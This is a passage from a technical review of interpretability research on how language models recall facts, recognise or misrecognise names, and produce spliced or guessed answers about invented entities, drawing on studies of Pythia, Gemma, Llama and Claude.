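Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) argue in *Summing Up the Facts* that recall works more like adding up votes than like the database query the steps so far resemble, in which the relation selects one fact from a list. In Pythia 2.8B, an open model with 2.8 billion parameters, they calculated how far each attention head raised or lowered the score of each possible next word. They also separated the parts of each head's output that came from the subject and from the relation.

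For the prompt "Fact: The Colosseum is in the country of", subject heads raise the scores of words associated with the Colosseum, such as "Italy" and "Rome". Relation heads raise the scores of countries, such as "Italy" and "Spain". Mixed heads do both, and MLP layers at the final token raise the scores of countries in general. "Italy" gets the highest score because both the subject and the relation contribute to it.

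Subject heads can be active even when the information they supply is irrelevant. Given "Michael Jordan is from the country of", one head still raised the score of "basketball". The output of relation heads mostly didn't depend on the subject, and replacing their activity with activity from other prompts didn't reduce accuracy on average.

Later work supports parts of this account. According to *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026), other researchers have separated the relation from the subject at the final token and moved it between prompts. *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026) constructs a one-layer network that recalls facts using one attention head for the subject and another for the relation.

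Chughtai and colleagues tested only known facts, but for invented names their account leads to the same prediction as the construction by Nichani and colleagues: a typical guess or, if the name is close enough to a real one, a splice. We can write an answer's score as

score(answer) = relation's contribution + name's contribution

Suppose that "director" adds 4 points to each of twelve directors, including Lumet, and that "12 Angry Men" adds 4 points to each of Lumet, Henry Fonda and 1957. Lumet then has 8 points, and the other eleven directors, Fonda and 1957 have 4 each. If these are the only possible answers, the softmax function gives Lumet a probability of 0.81.

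When an invented title brings up nothing, the relation still adds 4 points to every director, so each has a probability of about 0.08 and the answer is a typical guess.

If "20 Angry Men" contributes half as much as the real title, Lumet has 6 points and a probability of 0.40, compared with 0.05 for each other director. The name also adds 2 points each to Fonda and 1957, but they gain nothing from "director" and score well below Lumet. The most likely answer therefore attaches a real director's name, rather than an actor's, to a film that does not exist.

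Here the relation adds equally to all twelve directors' scores, so even a small contribution from the name puts Lumet ahead. In Pythia, however, relation heads consistently raised some answers more than others. If "director" gave Steven Spielberg 3 more points than the other directors, the model would answer Spielberg despite the 2 points "20 Angry Men" gives Lumet. The answer would again be a typical guess, though the donor's fact would still be visible inside the model.

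A name's contribution could come from only part of it. A possible example from *HalluLens* is "Koponeniella brandegeei", whose second word may have been enough to suggest Mexico. Later attention heads may also attend less to an unfamiliar name, which would weaken its contribution.

Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, come closest to testing this prediction. They applied causal tracing to GPT-2 XL and two Llama 2 models and separated remembered facts from two kinds of guess. The first was a confident answer that matched a single superficial cue, such as South Korean citizenship for someone with a Korean-sounding name. To collect these guesses, they used a name generator to invent people about whom the models could have memorised nothing. The second was an answer that changed when they reworded the prompt.

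Remembered facts depended on middle MLP layers at the name, as in earlier work. Both kinds of guess depended critically on late MLP layers at the final token. This fits the additive account, in which those layers favour suitable answers whatever the subject. If a splice uses the donor's stored fact, its trace should look more like a remembered fact's than a guess's. Saynova and colleagues didn't look for this pattern, and their filter for superficial cues would probably have excluded most splices.

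They also found that earlier attempts to trace recall may have included many guesses. Of the 1,209 facts in a standard set for GPT-2 XL, 510 were likely to involve superficial cues, and 365 were about subjects so obscure that the model was unlikely to have memorised the fact.

### How a model looks up a name of several tokens

Many people are called Michael, and many are called Jordan, so a model has to combine the two tokens to identify the basketball player. In a 2023 project called "Fact Finding", Google DeepMind's interpretability team, including Nanda, studied how Pythia 2.8B does this. They used the names of 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%.

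The team simplified the process into a much smaller network. For two-token names, the first two layers roughly add a vector for the first name to one for the surname. Five MLP layers turn this sum into information about the athlete, and an attention head in layer 16 extracts the sport. The simplified network was right for about 86% of the athletes, all of whom the team had selected because the full model got their sport right.

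The lookup barely depended on the question, since the sport could be read from the hidden state almost as accurately when the prompt contained only the name. The model would presumably do the same lookup for "20 Angry Men" as soon as it read the title, before it could use any later text.

Adding name vectors creates a problem for unfamiliar combinations. Suppose a neuron detects basketball players by adding a score for the first name to a score for the surname, and responds if the total is above a threshold *t*. If it responds to both Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan, then

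(Michael + Jordan) + (Tim + Duncan) > 2*t*

The same four scores also make up Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan, so the totals for these two names also add up to more than 2*t*. At least one total must therefore exceed *t*, and the neuron will respond to that name. The model would then treat someone with that name as a basketball player because two real players each share part of it.

MLP layers can avoid this by responding to the combination rather than to each part separately. Google DeepMind measured how much they do this on a scale where 0% means the result is still a simple sum and 100% means the sum's structure is gone. Individual MLP outputs mostly reached 60% to 70%. The full hidden state, which also retains earlier information, reached only about 50% after the last of the five layers. An unfamiliar combination may therefore carry some information about people whose names share its parts.

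The team also considered whether early layers might scramble every name into a nearly unique code before looking it up. "12 Angry Men" and "20 Angry Men" would then have unrelated codes, making splices through this route unlikely. The strong version of this idea failed because some information about an athlete's sport was already readable in the layers that should only have been scrambling the name. MLP outputs were also larger for known names than for unfamiliar combinations of the same first names and surnames, whereas a pure scrambling step would treat both alike.

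None of these tests shows that an unfamiliar name receives a donor's attribute. They measure hidden states rather than answers, and an answer of "basketball" for Michael Duncan could come from either Michael Jordan or Tim Duncan. With only three sports to choose from, it could also be a lucky guess.

Google DeepMind's team says it mostly failed to work out how the MLP layers perform the lookup. It found a neuron that responded more to baseball players, with an AUROC of about 0.89, but many other neurons also contributed. Two years later, *Stuffing MLPs Full of Facts* (Dugan, Garcia and colleagues, 2025) still described the mechanisms of fact storage as unclear.

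### Two ways for recall to fail

Yu, Cao and colleagues asked which step fails when a model gives a wrong answer (*Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Model Non-Factual Hallucinations*, 2024). They tested Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B and GPT-J on tens of thousands of fill-in-the-blank questions about real things. Llama 2 answered about 50% correctly and the other two about 25% each, which left more than 23,000 errors per model.

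For each error, the researchers applied the logit lens to the MLP outputs at the subject's last token. If the correct answer ranked in the top 1% of the vocabulary in at least one layer, they concluded that the model had retrieved it but failed to select it, and called this an extraction failure. If the answer never reached the top 1%, they called the error an enrichment failure, meaning that the MLP layers had retrieved too little about the subject.

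| Model | Enrichment failures | Extraction failures |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 22.1% | 77.9% |
| Pythia 6.9B | 30.2% | 69.8% |
| GPT-J | 67.3% | 32.7% |

The dividing line is somewhat arbitrary. For Llama 2, the top 1% means the top 320 tokens, and a common answer such as "English" might rank that high even if the model hasn't retrieved a fact about the subject.

Yu and colleagues therefore also checked the distinction by adding noise to the subject, keeping cases where the noise made the model more truthful, and swapping individual outputs between the original and noisy runs. Enrichment failures depended most on MLP outputs in lower layers at the subject, while extraction failures depended most on attention outputs in upper layers just before the answer.

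Noise was also less likely to correct enrichment failures than extraction failures. For enrichment failures, 86% of the noise samples did not make the model prefer the correct answer, compared with 45% for extraction failures. This makes sense if the correct answer is already available in an extraction failure and a small change is enough for the model to prefer it.

In both enrichment and extraction failures, the subject was more strongly associated with the wrong answer than with the correct one. Yu and colleagues measured this association from the starting vectors for the subject and answer, before any layer had processed them. Its average strength was 0.81 for the wrong answer and 0.47 for the correct one in enrichment failures, and 1.69 and 1.17 in extraction failures. Yu and colleagues also write that models are less certain when enrichment fails, but their figures show slightly higher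 entropy (a measure of uncertainty) when extraction fails, at 4.76 compared with 4.54.

A splice fits neither category exactly. In an extraction failure, the model has the right fact about the subject but selects another, as when it names Sydney as Australia's capital. No film called "20 Angry Men" exists, so the model has no right fact to select. If it answers "Lumet", its late heads have selected a director rather than an actor or a year, as they usually do.

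Enrichment failure is closer to the case of a nonexistent subject, because the model has no facts about the subject. But Yu and colleagues say these errors typically involve little-known subjects and often produce nonsensical answers, which sounds more like guessing. Their test checks only whether the correct answer is missing, not what the MLP layers retrieved instead. It would therefore not distinguish a guess about an obscure real film from a fact taken from a famous one.

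Researchers could use the same method to separate them by looking for the donor's fact. In a splice, Lumet should rank unusually high at the last token of "20 Angry Men", before the model uses the relation. A fair test would put the title first, as in "20 Angry Men was directed by", and compare Lumet's rank there with his rank after other invented titles. If he ranked unusually high only after the similar title, the splice would have started during enrichment.

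Yu and colleagues also tried to repair both steps by training models to retrieve the correct answer in the MLP layers and suppress the wrong one in attention. Llama 2 then correctly answered 47.6% of reworded versions of questions it had got wrong, compared with 41.8% after ordinary fine-tuning. This training needs a correct answer for every question, so it can't be used directly on questions about invented things.

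### Can tracing find the point of no return?

*Distributional Semantics Tracing*, the source of the Elon Ganor example, tries to locate the layer at which a wrong association takes over. The method combines several existing techniques to draw a network of concepts for each layer, with weighted links between them. It then calculates

strength = total weight of correct pathways / total weight of all active pathways

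*Distributional Semantics Tracing* identifies three points in the development of an error. At the onset layer, the correct pathway begins to weaken as a competing association appears. At the inversion point, the wrong association becomes stronger than the correct one. At the commitment layer, the correct pathway has collapsed and the error is supposedly inevitable. In one example from a Qwen 3 model, the idea of money began to compete with the idea of a river at layer 15, and the error was settled by layer 28.

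Across the tests, average strength had a correlation of −0.863 with the hallucination rate. But someone has to know which pathways are correct to calculate the score, and the method takes it from the final layer, just before the output. If wrong associations dominate there, a wrong answer is to be expected. The correlation is therefore weak evidence that the method can predict an error or find its cause.

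The claim of a point of no return also needs a direct test, such as strengthening the correct association after the commitment layer and checking whether the answer stays wrong. The paper suggests this layer as a target for such changes and acknowledges that it hasn't causally isolated the two competing pathways.

*Distributional Semantics Tracing* also reports that its explanations are more faithful than those of other methods, with an average score of 0.71 on one benchmark, compared with 0.62 for a combination of rival methods. Half of this score depends on whether the explanation's logic leads to the correct conclusion, not on whether the model followed that logic. The score agreed closely with ratings from five language models, but those models rated only the written explanations and couldn't check what had happened inside the network.

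The strength score is especially hard to apply to invented entities. "20 Angry Men" has no true director for a pathway to lead to, so the numerator is zero whether the model answers "Lumet" or picks a director at random. A useful version of the score for splices would compare the donor's pathway with other wrong pathways, or with one that leads to abstention.

### The facts and models behind the maps

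Most of these maps describe successful recall of facts about real things.

| Study | Main models | What the prompts tested |
|---|---|---|
| Meng and colleagues | GPT-2 XL | Known facts |
| Geva and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, GPT-J | Facts the model recalled correctly |
| Chughtai and colleagues | Pythia 2.8B | Facts with the correct answer among the ten likeliest tokens |
| Google DeepMind | Pythia 2.8B | Athletes whose sport the model named correctly |
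| Saynova and colleagues | GPT-2 XL, Llama 2 7B and 13B | Remembered facts and guesses, some about generated names |
| Yu and colleagues | Llama 2 7B, Pythia 6.9B, GPT-J | Correct and wrong answers about real things |
| Choe and colleagues | 17 models, with main results from four of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters | Facts the models recalled correctly |

This selection makes sense for studying memory, but it leaves out the cases that matter most for splices. When a model correctly answers a question about a real film, it retrieves facts about that same film, so the experiments can't show how different a title could be from the real one before retrieval fails. Saynova and colleagues do include names that belong to nobody, but they didn't design them to resemble particular famous names.

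The prompts also give the models little chance to abstain. Most are unfinished sentences that need one more word, and most of the models are base models. A chat model might retrieve Lumet at the title's last token and still reply that it doesn't recognise the film. Tracing the donor's fact would then reveal interference in memory, even though the answer contained no splice.

Preliminary results from Chughtai and colleagues suggest that relation heads depend more on the subject in larger models. If so, the relation's contribution would vary from film to film, and researchers would find it harder to separate a typical guess from a donor's influence by treating the output as the sum of the subject's and relation's contributions.

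## Tracing how a model recognises, or wrongly recognises, a name

Even when a chat model has retrieved a donor's fact, whether it answers depends partly on a familiarity signal, which internally represents whether the model recognises a name. A model can recognise a name without knowing the fact the user asked for. By changing such signals, researchers have made chat models decline questions about famous athletes and write biographies of people who don't exist.

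### Features for known and unknown names

Ferrando and colleagues searched for the signal in Google's Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers. They counted an entity as known if the base model got at least two of its attributes right, and as unknown if it got them all wrong. They discarded the rest and compared the two groups. Some of the labels are probably wrong, because a model can guess facts correctly about an obscure player or miss the few facts tested about a player it does know.

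They then ran sparse autoencoders on the hidden state at the last token of each name and counted how often each feature was active. For features that mark unknown entities, they calculated

separation score = share of unknown entities that activate the feature − share of known entities that activate it

A feature active for 80% of unknown entities and 10% of known ones would score 0.7, the difference between the two rates. For features that mark known entities, the score is the rate for known entities minus the rate for unknown ones. The best scores rose through the early layers, peaked around layer 9 and then stayed roughly level.

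To find features that work for any kind of name, Ferrando and colleagues scored each feature separately on players, films, cities and songs, and kept the one with the highest minimum score across the four. This gave them a known-entity feature and an unknown-entity feature, both in the middle layers. They also tested the features on the titles of 283 songs released after the models' training data ended. The unknown-entity features were active more often on these titles, and the known-entity features less often.

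The unknown-entity feature was active on "20 Angry Men", the invented Beatles song "Turquoise Submarine" and "Michael Joordan". The known-entity feature was active on the originals, "12 Angry Men", "Yellow Submarine" and "Michael Jordan". Gemma can therefore distinguish at least some near-copies from the originals. The unknown-entity feature is a more explicit warning than the lower probability in the earlier film calculation.

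These are selected examples, and Ferrando and colleagues don't report how often near-copies activate the feature. An active unknown-entity feature also doesn't show that the model has failed to connect the name to the real entity. "20 Angry Men" could in principle bring up facts about "12 Angry Men" even while the hidden state marks it as unfamiliar, much like the misspellings that still activated the Obama neuron in another model.

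### Adding and removing the features

To test whether the features affect behaviour, Ferrando and colleagues asked the chat version of Gemma 2 2B 100 questions about unknown entities. The unmodified model declined to answer some of them. When the researchers added the unknown-entity feature from the last token of the name to the end of the prompt, the model declined almost all of them. Adding the known-entity feature slightly reduced refusals. They also steered with ten random features for comparison.

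In one example, adding the unknown-entity feature made the model decline to answer a question about a well-known basketball player. In another, the unmodified model declined to answer a question about a nonexistent player called Wilson Brown, but adding the known-entity feature made it invent an answer.

They also edited the model's weights so that no component could write to the unknown-entity feature's direction:

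*W*new = *W* − *W dᵀd*

Here *W* is a matrix whose output goes into the hidden state, and *d* is the feature's direction, written as a unit row vector. The edited model declined far fewer questions. The same experiments had weaker effects in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

The autoencoders were trained on the base model's activations, yet their features changed how the chat model behaved. Ferrando and colleagues conclude that chat training reused a signal the base model already had. Base models rarely decline to answer, but the signal is still useful to them because it indicates whether there are facts about a name to retrieve.

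Attention heads may be one place where the signal matters. Two heads in layers 18 and 20 extract attributes from a name and move them to the prompt's final token. They attended more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-entity feature reduced their attention even to a known name, and adding the known-entity feature increased it.

This could affect what the model answers as well as whether it answers. If the title's last token contains facts about "12 Angry Men", an active unknown-entity feature would reduce how many of them reach the answer, which would favour a typical guess over a splice. Adding the known-entity feature might instead lead the model to name Lumet. Wilson Brown is a poor test of this because the name doesn't resemble any single famous player's name.

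The features had less influence on the model's answers about its own knowledge. Gemma 2 2B favoured "Yes" when asked whether it was sure it knew an entity, even an unknown one. The unknown-entity feature weakened this tendency for known names, and the known-entity feature slightly strengthened it for unknown names.

Ferrando and colleagues found a separate uncertainty feature in the chat version of an older model, Gemma 2B. They measured it at the end of the question, just before the answer began, and considered only questions that the model answered. The feature separated wrong answers from right ones with an AUROC of 0.732. In ordinary text, it was active on statements about missing information, such as a fire whose cause was still under investigation. A model can recognise a name and still lack the requested fact, so the uncertainty feature can be active even when the name is recognised.

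### Declining by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues traced a related mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built a replacement model that uses interpretable features in place of the MLP neurons, mapped how these features influence one another, and then tested parts of the map by changing the features in Claude itself.

When a user asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, features related to sport pushed Claude towards naming one, but a group of "can't answer" features pushed harder towards an apology. Features that are active in almost any chat-format conversation activated the "can't answer" group, so Claude appears to decline by default. A group of unfamiliar-name features added to the push towards an apology. These also seem to be on by default whenever a name appears, because they respond to the pieces of "Michael Batkin" and to a general feature for first names.

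For Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activated others that represent known entities and known answers. These suppressed the "can't answer" features, and Claude replied "Basketball". On this account, Claude declines to answer about Batkin because nothing about the name suppresses the "can't answer" features, which are on by default, so it doesn't need to detect that the name is unknown.

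The other two cases concern papers by particular researchers. Claude declined to name a paper by Josh Batson, who worked on the project, and none of the known-answer features were active. When asked about Andrej Karpathy, it named a paper, but the answer was wrong. Several known-answer and known-entity features were active for Karpathy, though less strongly than for Jordan.

| Name in the question | Known-answer features | Usual reply | Effect of changing those features |
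|---|---|---|---|
| Michael Jordan | Active | "Basketball" | Suppressing them sometimes led to replies such as "Hypothetical" |
| Michael Batkin | Too weak to prevent an apology | An apology | Activating them led to a seemingly random sport |
| Josh Batson | Inactive | An apology | Activating them led to an invented answer |
| Andrej Karpathy | Weakly active | A famous paper by other people | Suppressing them strongly led to a refusal |

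The Karpathy case is the only one of the four in which Claude made the mistake without any intervention. Recognising the name seems to have switched off Claude's default refusal, even though it had no paper to offer. Suppressing the recognition features brought the refusal back, which supports this explanation.

The same route could lead to a splice. Suppose "20 Angry Men" partly activates Claude's features for "12 Angry Men". Those features could supply Lumet's name and also switch off the refusal by activating the known-entity features. Lindsey and colleagues didn't test invented titles that resemble real ones, and in Gemma "20 Angry Men" activates the unknown-entity feature.

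Some of Lindsey and colleagues' results fit this account poorly. Activating the unfamiliar-name features did not make Claude decline the question about Jordan. The researchers also had to change features much more than the features normally vary to get interesting effects, and they conclude that the features and connections they found are only part of the mechanism. Their maps gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the cases they published come from those successes.

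### Recognition without a donor

The known-answer features that made Claude name a sport for Batkin indicate that an answer is available, but not which one, so Claude only made a typical guess. False recognition therefore explains why a model answers, but to attach real facts to something that doesn't exist, the model must also take them from something that does.

An informal experiment posted to an online forum in 2026 compared how the base version of Gemma 2 2B processed the prompt "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" and the same prompt about Michael Jordan. The Jordan prompt activated 4,697 transcoder features that the Batkin prompt did not. Transcoders resemble sparse autoencoders but imitate what an MLP layer does. The experimenter then added the 4,697 features to the Batkin prompt at different strengths.

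| Strength of Jordan's features | Probability of "basketball" | Most likely next word |
|---|---|---|
| Not added | 3.4% | "golf" (12.1%) |
| 1× | 8.7% | "golf" (14.4%) |
| 2× | 12.5% | "basketball" (12.5%) |
| 5× | 1.6% | "course" (28.3%) |
| 10× | 0.6% | "course" (23.3%) |

At twice their normal strength, Jordan's features made the model attribute Jordan's sport to Batkin. Higher strengths mostly disrupted the model. The result differs from Claude's, as one would expect if Jordan's features carry facts about him and general recognition features don't.

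But this is one small test with one invented name, and the probability of "basketball" reached only 12.5%, compared with 72.8% for Jordan. The 4,697 features probably include some for basketball itself, so adding them would likely make that word more probable whatever the name. Adding a tennis player's features instead would show whether the answer changes to match the player they came from. In the opposite experiment, removing all 4,697 features from the Jordan prompt lowered "basketball" to 42.3%, but removing the same number of random features had about the same effect.

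The experiment also doesn't show that a similar name alone activates a donor's features. Batkin already shares a first name with Jordan, yet Gemma's output favoured golf before the intervention.

### A direction for making things up

In *Where Confabulation Lives*, Ardoin, Cai and Wunder (2025) compared a model's overall state on questions about real and invented things, rather than looking for single features. Their 1,510 prompts covered eight subjects, including medicine, law, proteins, celebrities and airports. They used web searches to check that the invented names had no major results.

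They recorded the hidden state in layer 14 of Llama 3 8B at the end of each prompt, then used sparse principal component analysis to reduce these states to a few main patterns of variation. They averaged the reduced states separately for real and invented things, and converted the difference between the two averages back into a direction they could add to the model's hidden state.

Pushing against this direction reduced how much Llama made up. When asked for the early signs of "Neuro-Osseous Flux Disorder", the unmodified model listed headaches, facial pain and numbness. After Ardoin and colleagues pushed it towards factual recall, its answer was that no such disorder existed. Pushing the other way changed the listed signs to loss of movement and changes in bone structure. Both sets of symptoms suit a name that combines "neuro" with a word for bone, and they changed with the steering, so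 they look like typical guesses.

Steering with the direction found from questions about celebrities also reduced invented answers on the other subjects. Moderate steering left answers about real things mostly unchanged, but at extreme strengths the model denied knowing some real entities too. Steering harder towards invention increased it up to a point, then reduced it, perhaps because the intervention had disrupted the output.

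A classifier trained on the celebrity prompts correctly sorted 95.8% of prompts from the other subjects on average, but one trained on the medical prompts sorted only 51.2% correctly, about the same as chance. Medicine itself was probably not the problem, because a classifier trained on the other subjects sorted the medical prompts with 92.5% accuracy, and in Qwen2.5-7B the medical prompts gave a direction that worked well on other subjects. Sparse principal component analysis finds the largest patterns without labels showing which names are invented, and in Llama's medical prompts those patterns may have been about something else.

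The signal also depends on the question. Ardoin and colleagues asked for the last letter of a celebrity's name, which requires no facts about the person. A direction learned from those questions classified the other subjects with 50.3% accuracy, even though half of the celebrities were still invented. Ferrando and colleagues found their feature at the end of the name, where a model may register that the name is familiar before it has read the rest of the question. Ardoin and colleagues may have found a later stage, in which the model prepares to answer a factual question about the name.

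The researchers acknowledge that their direction could combine several things, such as the unfamiliarity of a topic and a tendency to write creatively. Contrasting two groups of prompts can make a complicated process look like a single yes-or-no feature.

### Real facts among the inventions

Some of Llama's unmodified replies in *Where Confabulation Lives* contain facts that are true of something real and identifiable. Ardoin and colleagues print these replies to show how the direction varies from word to word, and don't trace the facts.

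Llama described the invented protein "Chlorokinase" as an enzyme that converts ribulose 1,5-bisphosphate and carbon dioxide into 3-phosphoglycerate in photosynthesis. The real enzyme that catalyses this reaction is RuBisCO, which plants use to capture carbon dioxide. This fits the definition of a spliced attribute well because a precise chemical reaction is much more distinctive than a sport or a director's name.

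In another reply, Llama described the invented celebrity "Thibault Ricard" as a chef with a Michelin-starred restaurant in Saint-Tropez called La Vague d'Or. The restaurant is real, but it became known under the chef Arnaud Donckele. Llama also gave the invented term "Epstein-Helmuth vaccine" as another name for BCG, a real tuberculosis vaccine.

None of these donors has a name that resembles the invented one. "Chloro-" suggests chlorophyll and therefore photosynthesis, and RuBisCO is the best-known enzyme in that process. A French name might suggest a French chef. The vaccine question was about treating autoimmune diseases, for which researchers have tested BCG. Llama may have inferred a plausible category from the name or question and then described a famous example of it.

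If so, a typical guess and a splice can be two steps in the same answer. The choice of donor would be a guess about the category, and the details would then come from that one real member. In the film example, by contrast, the near-identical title points directly to the donor. The replies don't show which process took place inside Llama, and nobody suppressed its representations of RuBisCO or BCG to see whether the answers changed.

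Other replies in the same set show the opposite pattern. When asked about the invented "Provisional Equity Amendment Act of 1967", Llama first placed it in South Africa, but when steered towards invention, it described an American property law. No single donor seems to determine that answer.

### Does the model normally use these features?

Adding a large amount of a feature can change a model's behaviour in ways that the feature's normal values never do. In *Does the Model Use the Feature?*, Che and Li (2026) tested this on the two features that Ferrando and colleagues had found in Gemma 2 2B.

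The original results mostly held up. The known-entity feature separated known from unknown names with an AUROC of 0.874. The unknown-entity feature had an AUROC of 0.745, so it could easily miss an invented title. Adding the unknown-entity feature at the original strength raised abstention from 33% to 79% on 400 questions about unknown entities. The scoring method explains part of the gap between 79% and near-total refusal. Under the original study's phrase-matching rule, the same steered replies gave an abstention rate of 92.3%.

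Che and Li then set the unknown-entity feature to a value near the top of its normal range, only at the end of the name. Abstention rose by 1.5 percentage points, which is too little to distinguish from no effect. When they set the feature to the level reached by the original steering, more than three times the highest value seen without intervention, abstention rose by 12 points.

In a stricter test, they swapped feature values between 148 matched pairs of questions, one about a known entity and one about an unknown entity. Gemma abstained 27.7 points more often on the unknown ones. The researchers measured how much of this difference a swap could reproduce:

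share carried by the feature = change in abstention after the swap / normal difference in abstention

Copying the unknown-entity feature's value into the question about a known entity reproduced 12% of the difference, and copying the known-entity feature's value reproduced 5%. Swaps in the other direction removed 7% and 20% of the difference, respectively. All four effects were small enough to be consistent with zero.

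These results don't rule out a role for familiarity. Che and Li changed a feature at one token, whereas Ferrando and colleagues edited the weights throughout the model and found a large drop in refusals. The signal may also be spread over many features. To test this possibility, Che and Li took the difference between the average hidden states for known and unknown entities and swapped values along that direction.

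| Model | Making a known name look unknown | Making an unknown name look known |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | Reproduced 27% of the difference | Removed 61% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Reproduced 89% | Removed 7% |

Llama usually abstained when a known name looked unfamiliar. Making an unknown name look familiar rarely led it to answer, but the same change had a much larger effect in Gemma. If this applies to invented titles, false recognition at the end of the title could cause many wrong answers in Gemma but few in Llama, where other signals would still lead the model to abstain.

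Che and Li also tested whether the known-entity feature carries facts, using 500 entities that have a common name and a rarer one, such as the game "Battlefield Play4Free", also called "BFP4F". Gemma's answers were 11.2 points more accurate with the common names. When the researchers copied the whole hidden state from the end of the common name into the question with the rare name, accuracy rose by 10.6 points. Copying only the known-entity feature lowered it by 0.2 points. As in the Batkin case, the feature marks a name as familiar, while the useful facts are elsewhere in the hidden state.

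Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, found an even sharper split between detection and control in the same chat model. They asked the model about fake places such as "Norlandia" and about real things. A probe separated the two groups perfectly from layer 5 onwards. A feature in layer 22 was active for 88% of the fake entities and none of the real ones, but multiplying it by up to 50 produced no additional refusals.

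The two studies changed different features at different depths, which may explain why this result seems to contradict the steering results of Ferrando and colleagues. The earlier unknown-entity feature comes before the heads in layers 18 and 20 that extract attributes. The feature in layer 22 comes after them, so changing it may be too late to affect what they retrieve. The studies also used different names. "Norlandia" sounds invented, so part of the perfect separation may reflect how the name looks.

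Galeone and colleagues also found that the direction that best distinguishes real from fake entities is almost at right angles to the one that produces a refusal. Adding a direction calculated from the average difference between real and fake entities made Gemma invent more answers. A model can therefore clearly distinguish fake entities from real ones internally and still not refuse to answer questions about the fake ones.

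### Familiarity and refusal in newer models

In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models*, Brzezinka (2026) tried the same steering idea in Gemma 4 12B, a newer model from the same family, using questions in Polish about 42 well-known athletes, 42 obscure ones and 42 invented ones. Brzezinka found a familiarity direction in layer 30 by subtracting the average hidden state for unfamiliar athletes from the average for well-known ones.

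Pushing the model strongly towards "unfamiliar" raised the refusal rate for well-known athletes from 24% to 100%. Pushing it towards "familiar" lowered the rate for obscure and invented athletes from 73% to zero, and the model wrote fluent biographies instead. Pushes of the same size in random directions never caused a refusal and often turned the output into nonsense. The familiarity direction also differed from a direction built by comparing declined questions with answered ones, so it wasn't simply a refusal direction.

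The experiment shows that the direction can control refusal, but not how much Gemma 4 relies on it in ordinary use. Brzezinka added the direction at every position, including while the model wrote its answer, and tested it on the same athletes used to calculate it. Che and Li's results on the earlier Gemma are a reason to also test changes within the normal range.

The biographies could be a good place to look for real facts attached to invented athletes. Brzezinka scored whether each answer was a coherent reply to a question about an unfamiliar athlete, but did not trace the career it described. If an invented athlete's name closely resembled a real athlete's, the biography might include the real athlete's medals or clubs.

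Many models don't decline to answer when a name is unfamiliar. In a larger set of Polish questions about people and cities, Qwen3 14B and two models adapted to Polish, Bielik 11B and PLLuM 12B, gave 1,600 answers each and never declined. A probe could still distinguish real names from invented ones in all three. Gemma 4 declined 246 of 400 questions about invented entities, but it also declined more than half of those about real people and only 3% of those about real cities. Some of its apparent caution about unknown names is therefore a general tendency to decline questions about people.

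Model families also differ on English questions. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* reports that a Llama model declined to answer 62.9% of the questions in PopQA, a test of facts about entities of varying popularity, while a Qwen model declined 1.7%. Che and Li also mention a replication in Qwen by Vicentino (2026), in which steering a single feature didn't make the model's confidence more accurate and removing several features made the model hallucinate more.

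*The Model Knows Your Project, Not You* (2026) measured which names models recognise. It found that some models regularly decline to answer about little-known names, while others always produce a confident biography, sometimes of the wrong person. A test that checked only for refusals would count even a biography of the wrong person as evidence that the model knew the name.

*HalluSAE* (2026) comes closer to locating the substitution itself. It links two sparse-autoencoder features, in layers 23 and 24, to "entity replacement" errors, and other features to wrong numbers. This suggests that swapping one entity for another may activate different features from other mistakes. The evidence is the kinds of error found in texts that strongly activate each feature, so it doesn't establish that the features cause the swap, or that they would activate when an answer about an invented film uses facts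 from a real entity.

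## How a model ties attributes to entities described in the prompt

A language model can recall facts about a name from its weights or take them from the prompt. If a user writes that Clara Voss directed "20 Angry Men" and then asks who directed it, the model can answer "Clara Voss" even though the film and the director are both made up. For an invented entity, the prompt is the only source of facts unless someone has trained the model on false facts about it.

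Binding is keeping track of which attribute belongs to which entity. When a prompt describes several entities, a model sometimes gives one an attribute that belongs to another. This error looks like a splice, but the misplaced fact comes from the prompt rather than from training.

### Tags that pair a name with its attribute

Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, gave a 30-billion-parameter LLaMA model short texts about two people. In one, Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand. When asked which city Bob lives in, the model should answer "Bangkok". It has to get Thailand's capital from its weights and Bob's link to Thailand from the prompt.

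They propose that the model marks "Alice" and "France" with one internal tag, called a binding ID, and "Bob" and "Thailand" with another. To answer a question about Bob, it finds the country with the same tag as Bob. The tag appears to be a vector that the model adds to the hidden state:

state at "Thailand" = vector for Thailand + tag for the second pair

This account makes two testable predictions:

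- **Factorizability:** Each item's hidden states contain the item and its tag, so a researcher can replace one item without disturbing the others. If the states at "France" give way to those for "Italy" from another prompt's first pair, Alice should now live in Rome and Bob should still live in Bangkok.
- **Position independence:** The model matches tags, not places in the text. Moving the two names or the two countries past each other should therefore leave the answers unchanged.

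Both predictions held. Moving the countries had a small side effect, because the model slightly favoured whichever country came later, whoever lived there.

Feng and Steinhardt then swapped the tags directly. They averaged hidden states over 500 samples to cancel out differences between particular countries and leave the difference between the two tags. They added this difference to the first country's state and subtracted it from the second's. They did the same for the names. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer, after a correction for its general preference for some answers.

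| Tags exchanged | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 100% |
| Between the countries | 0% | 3% |
| Between the names | 0% | 1% |
| Between both | 97% | 99% |

After one exchange, the model placed Alice in Bangkok and Bob in Paris. A second exchange restored the original pairs. Random vectors of the same length had almost no effect.

The tags also worked across tasks. Tags taken from a task about coloured shapes gave 71% accuracy on a version of the capitals task with three people, where guessing would give 33%. However, Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model linked names and attributes by a method other than binding IDs.

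### What the tags encode

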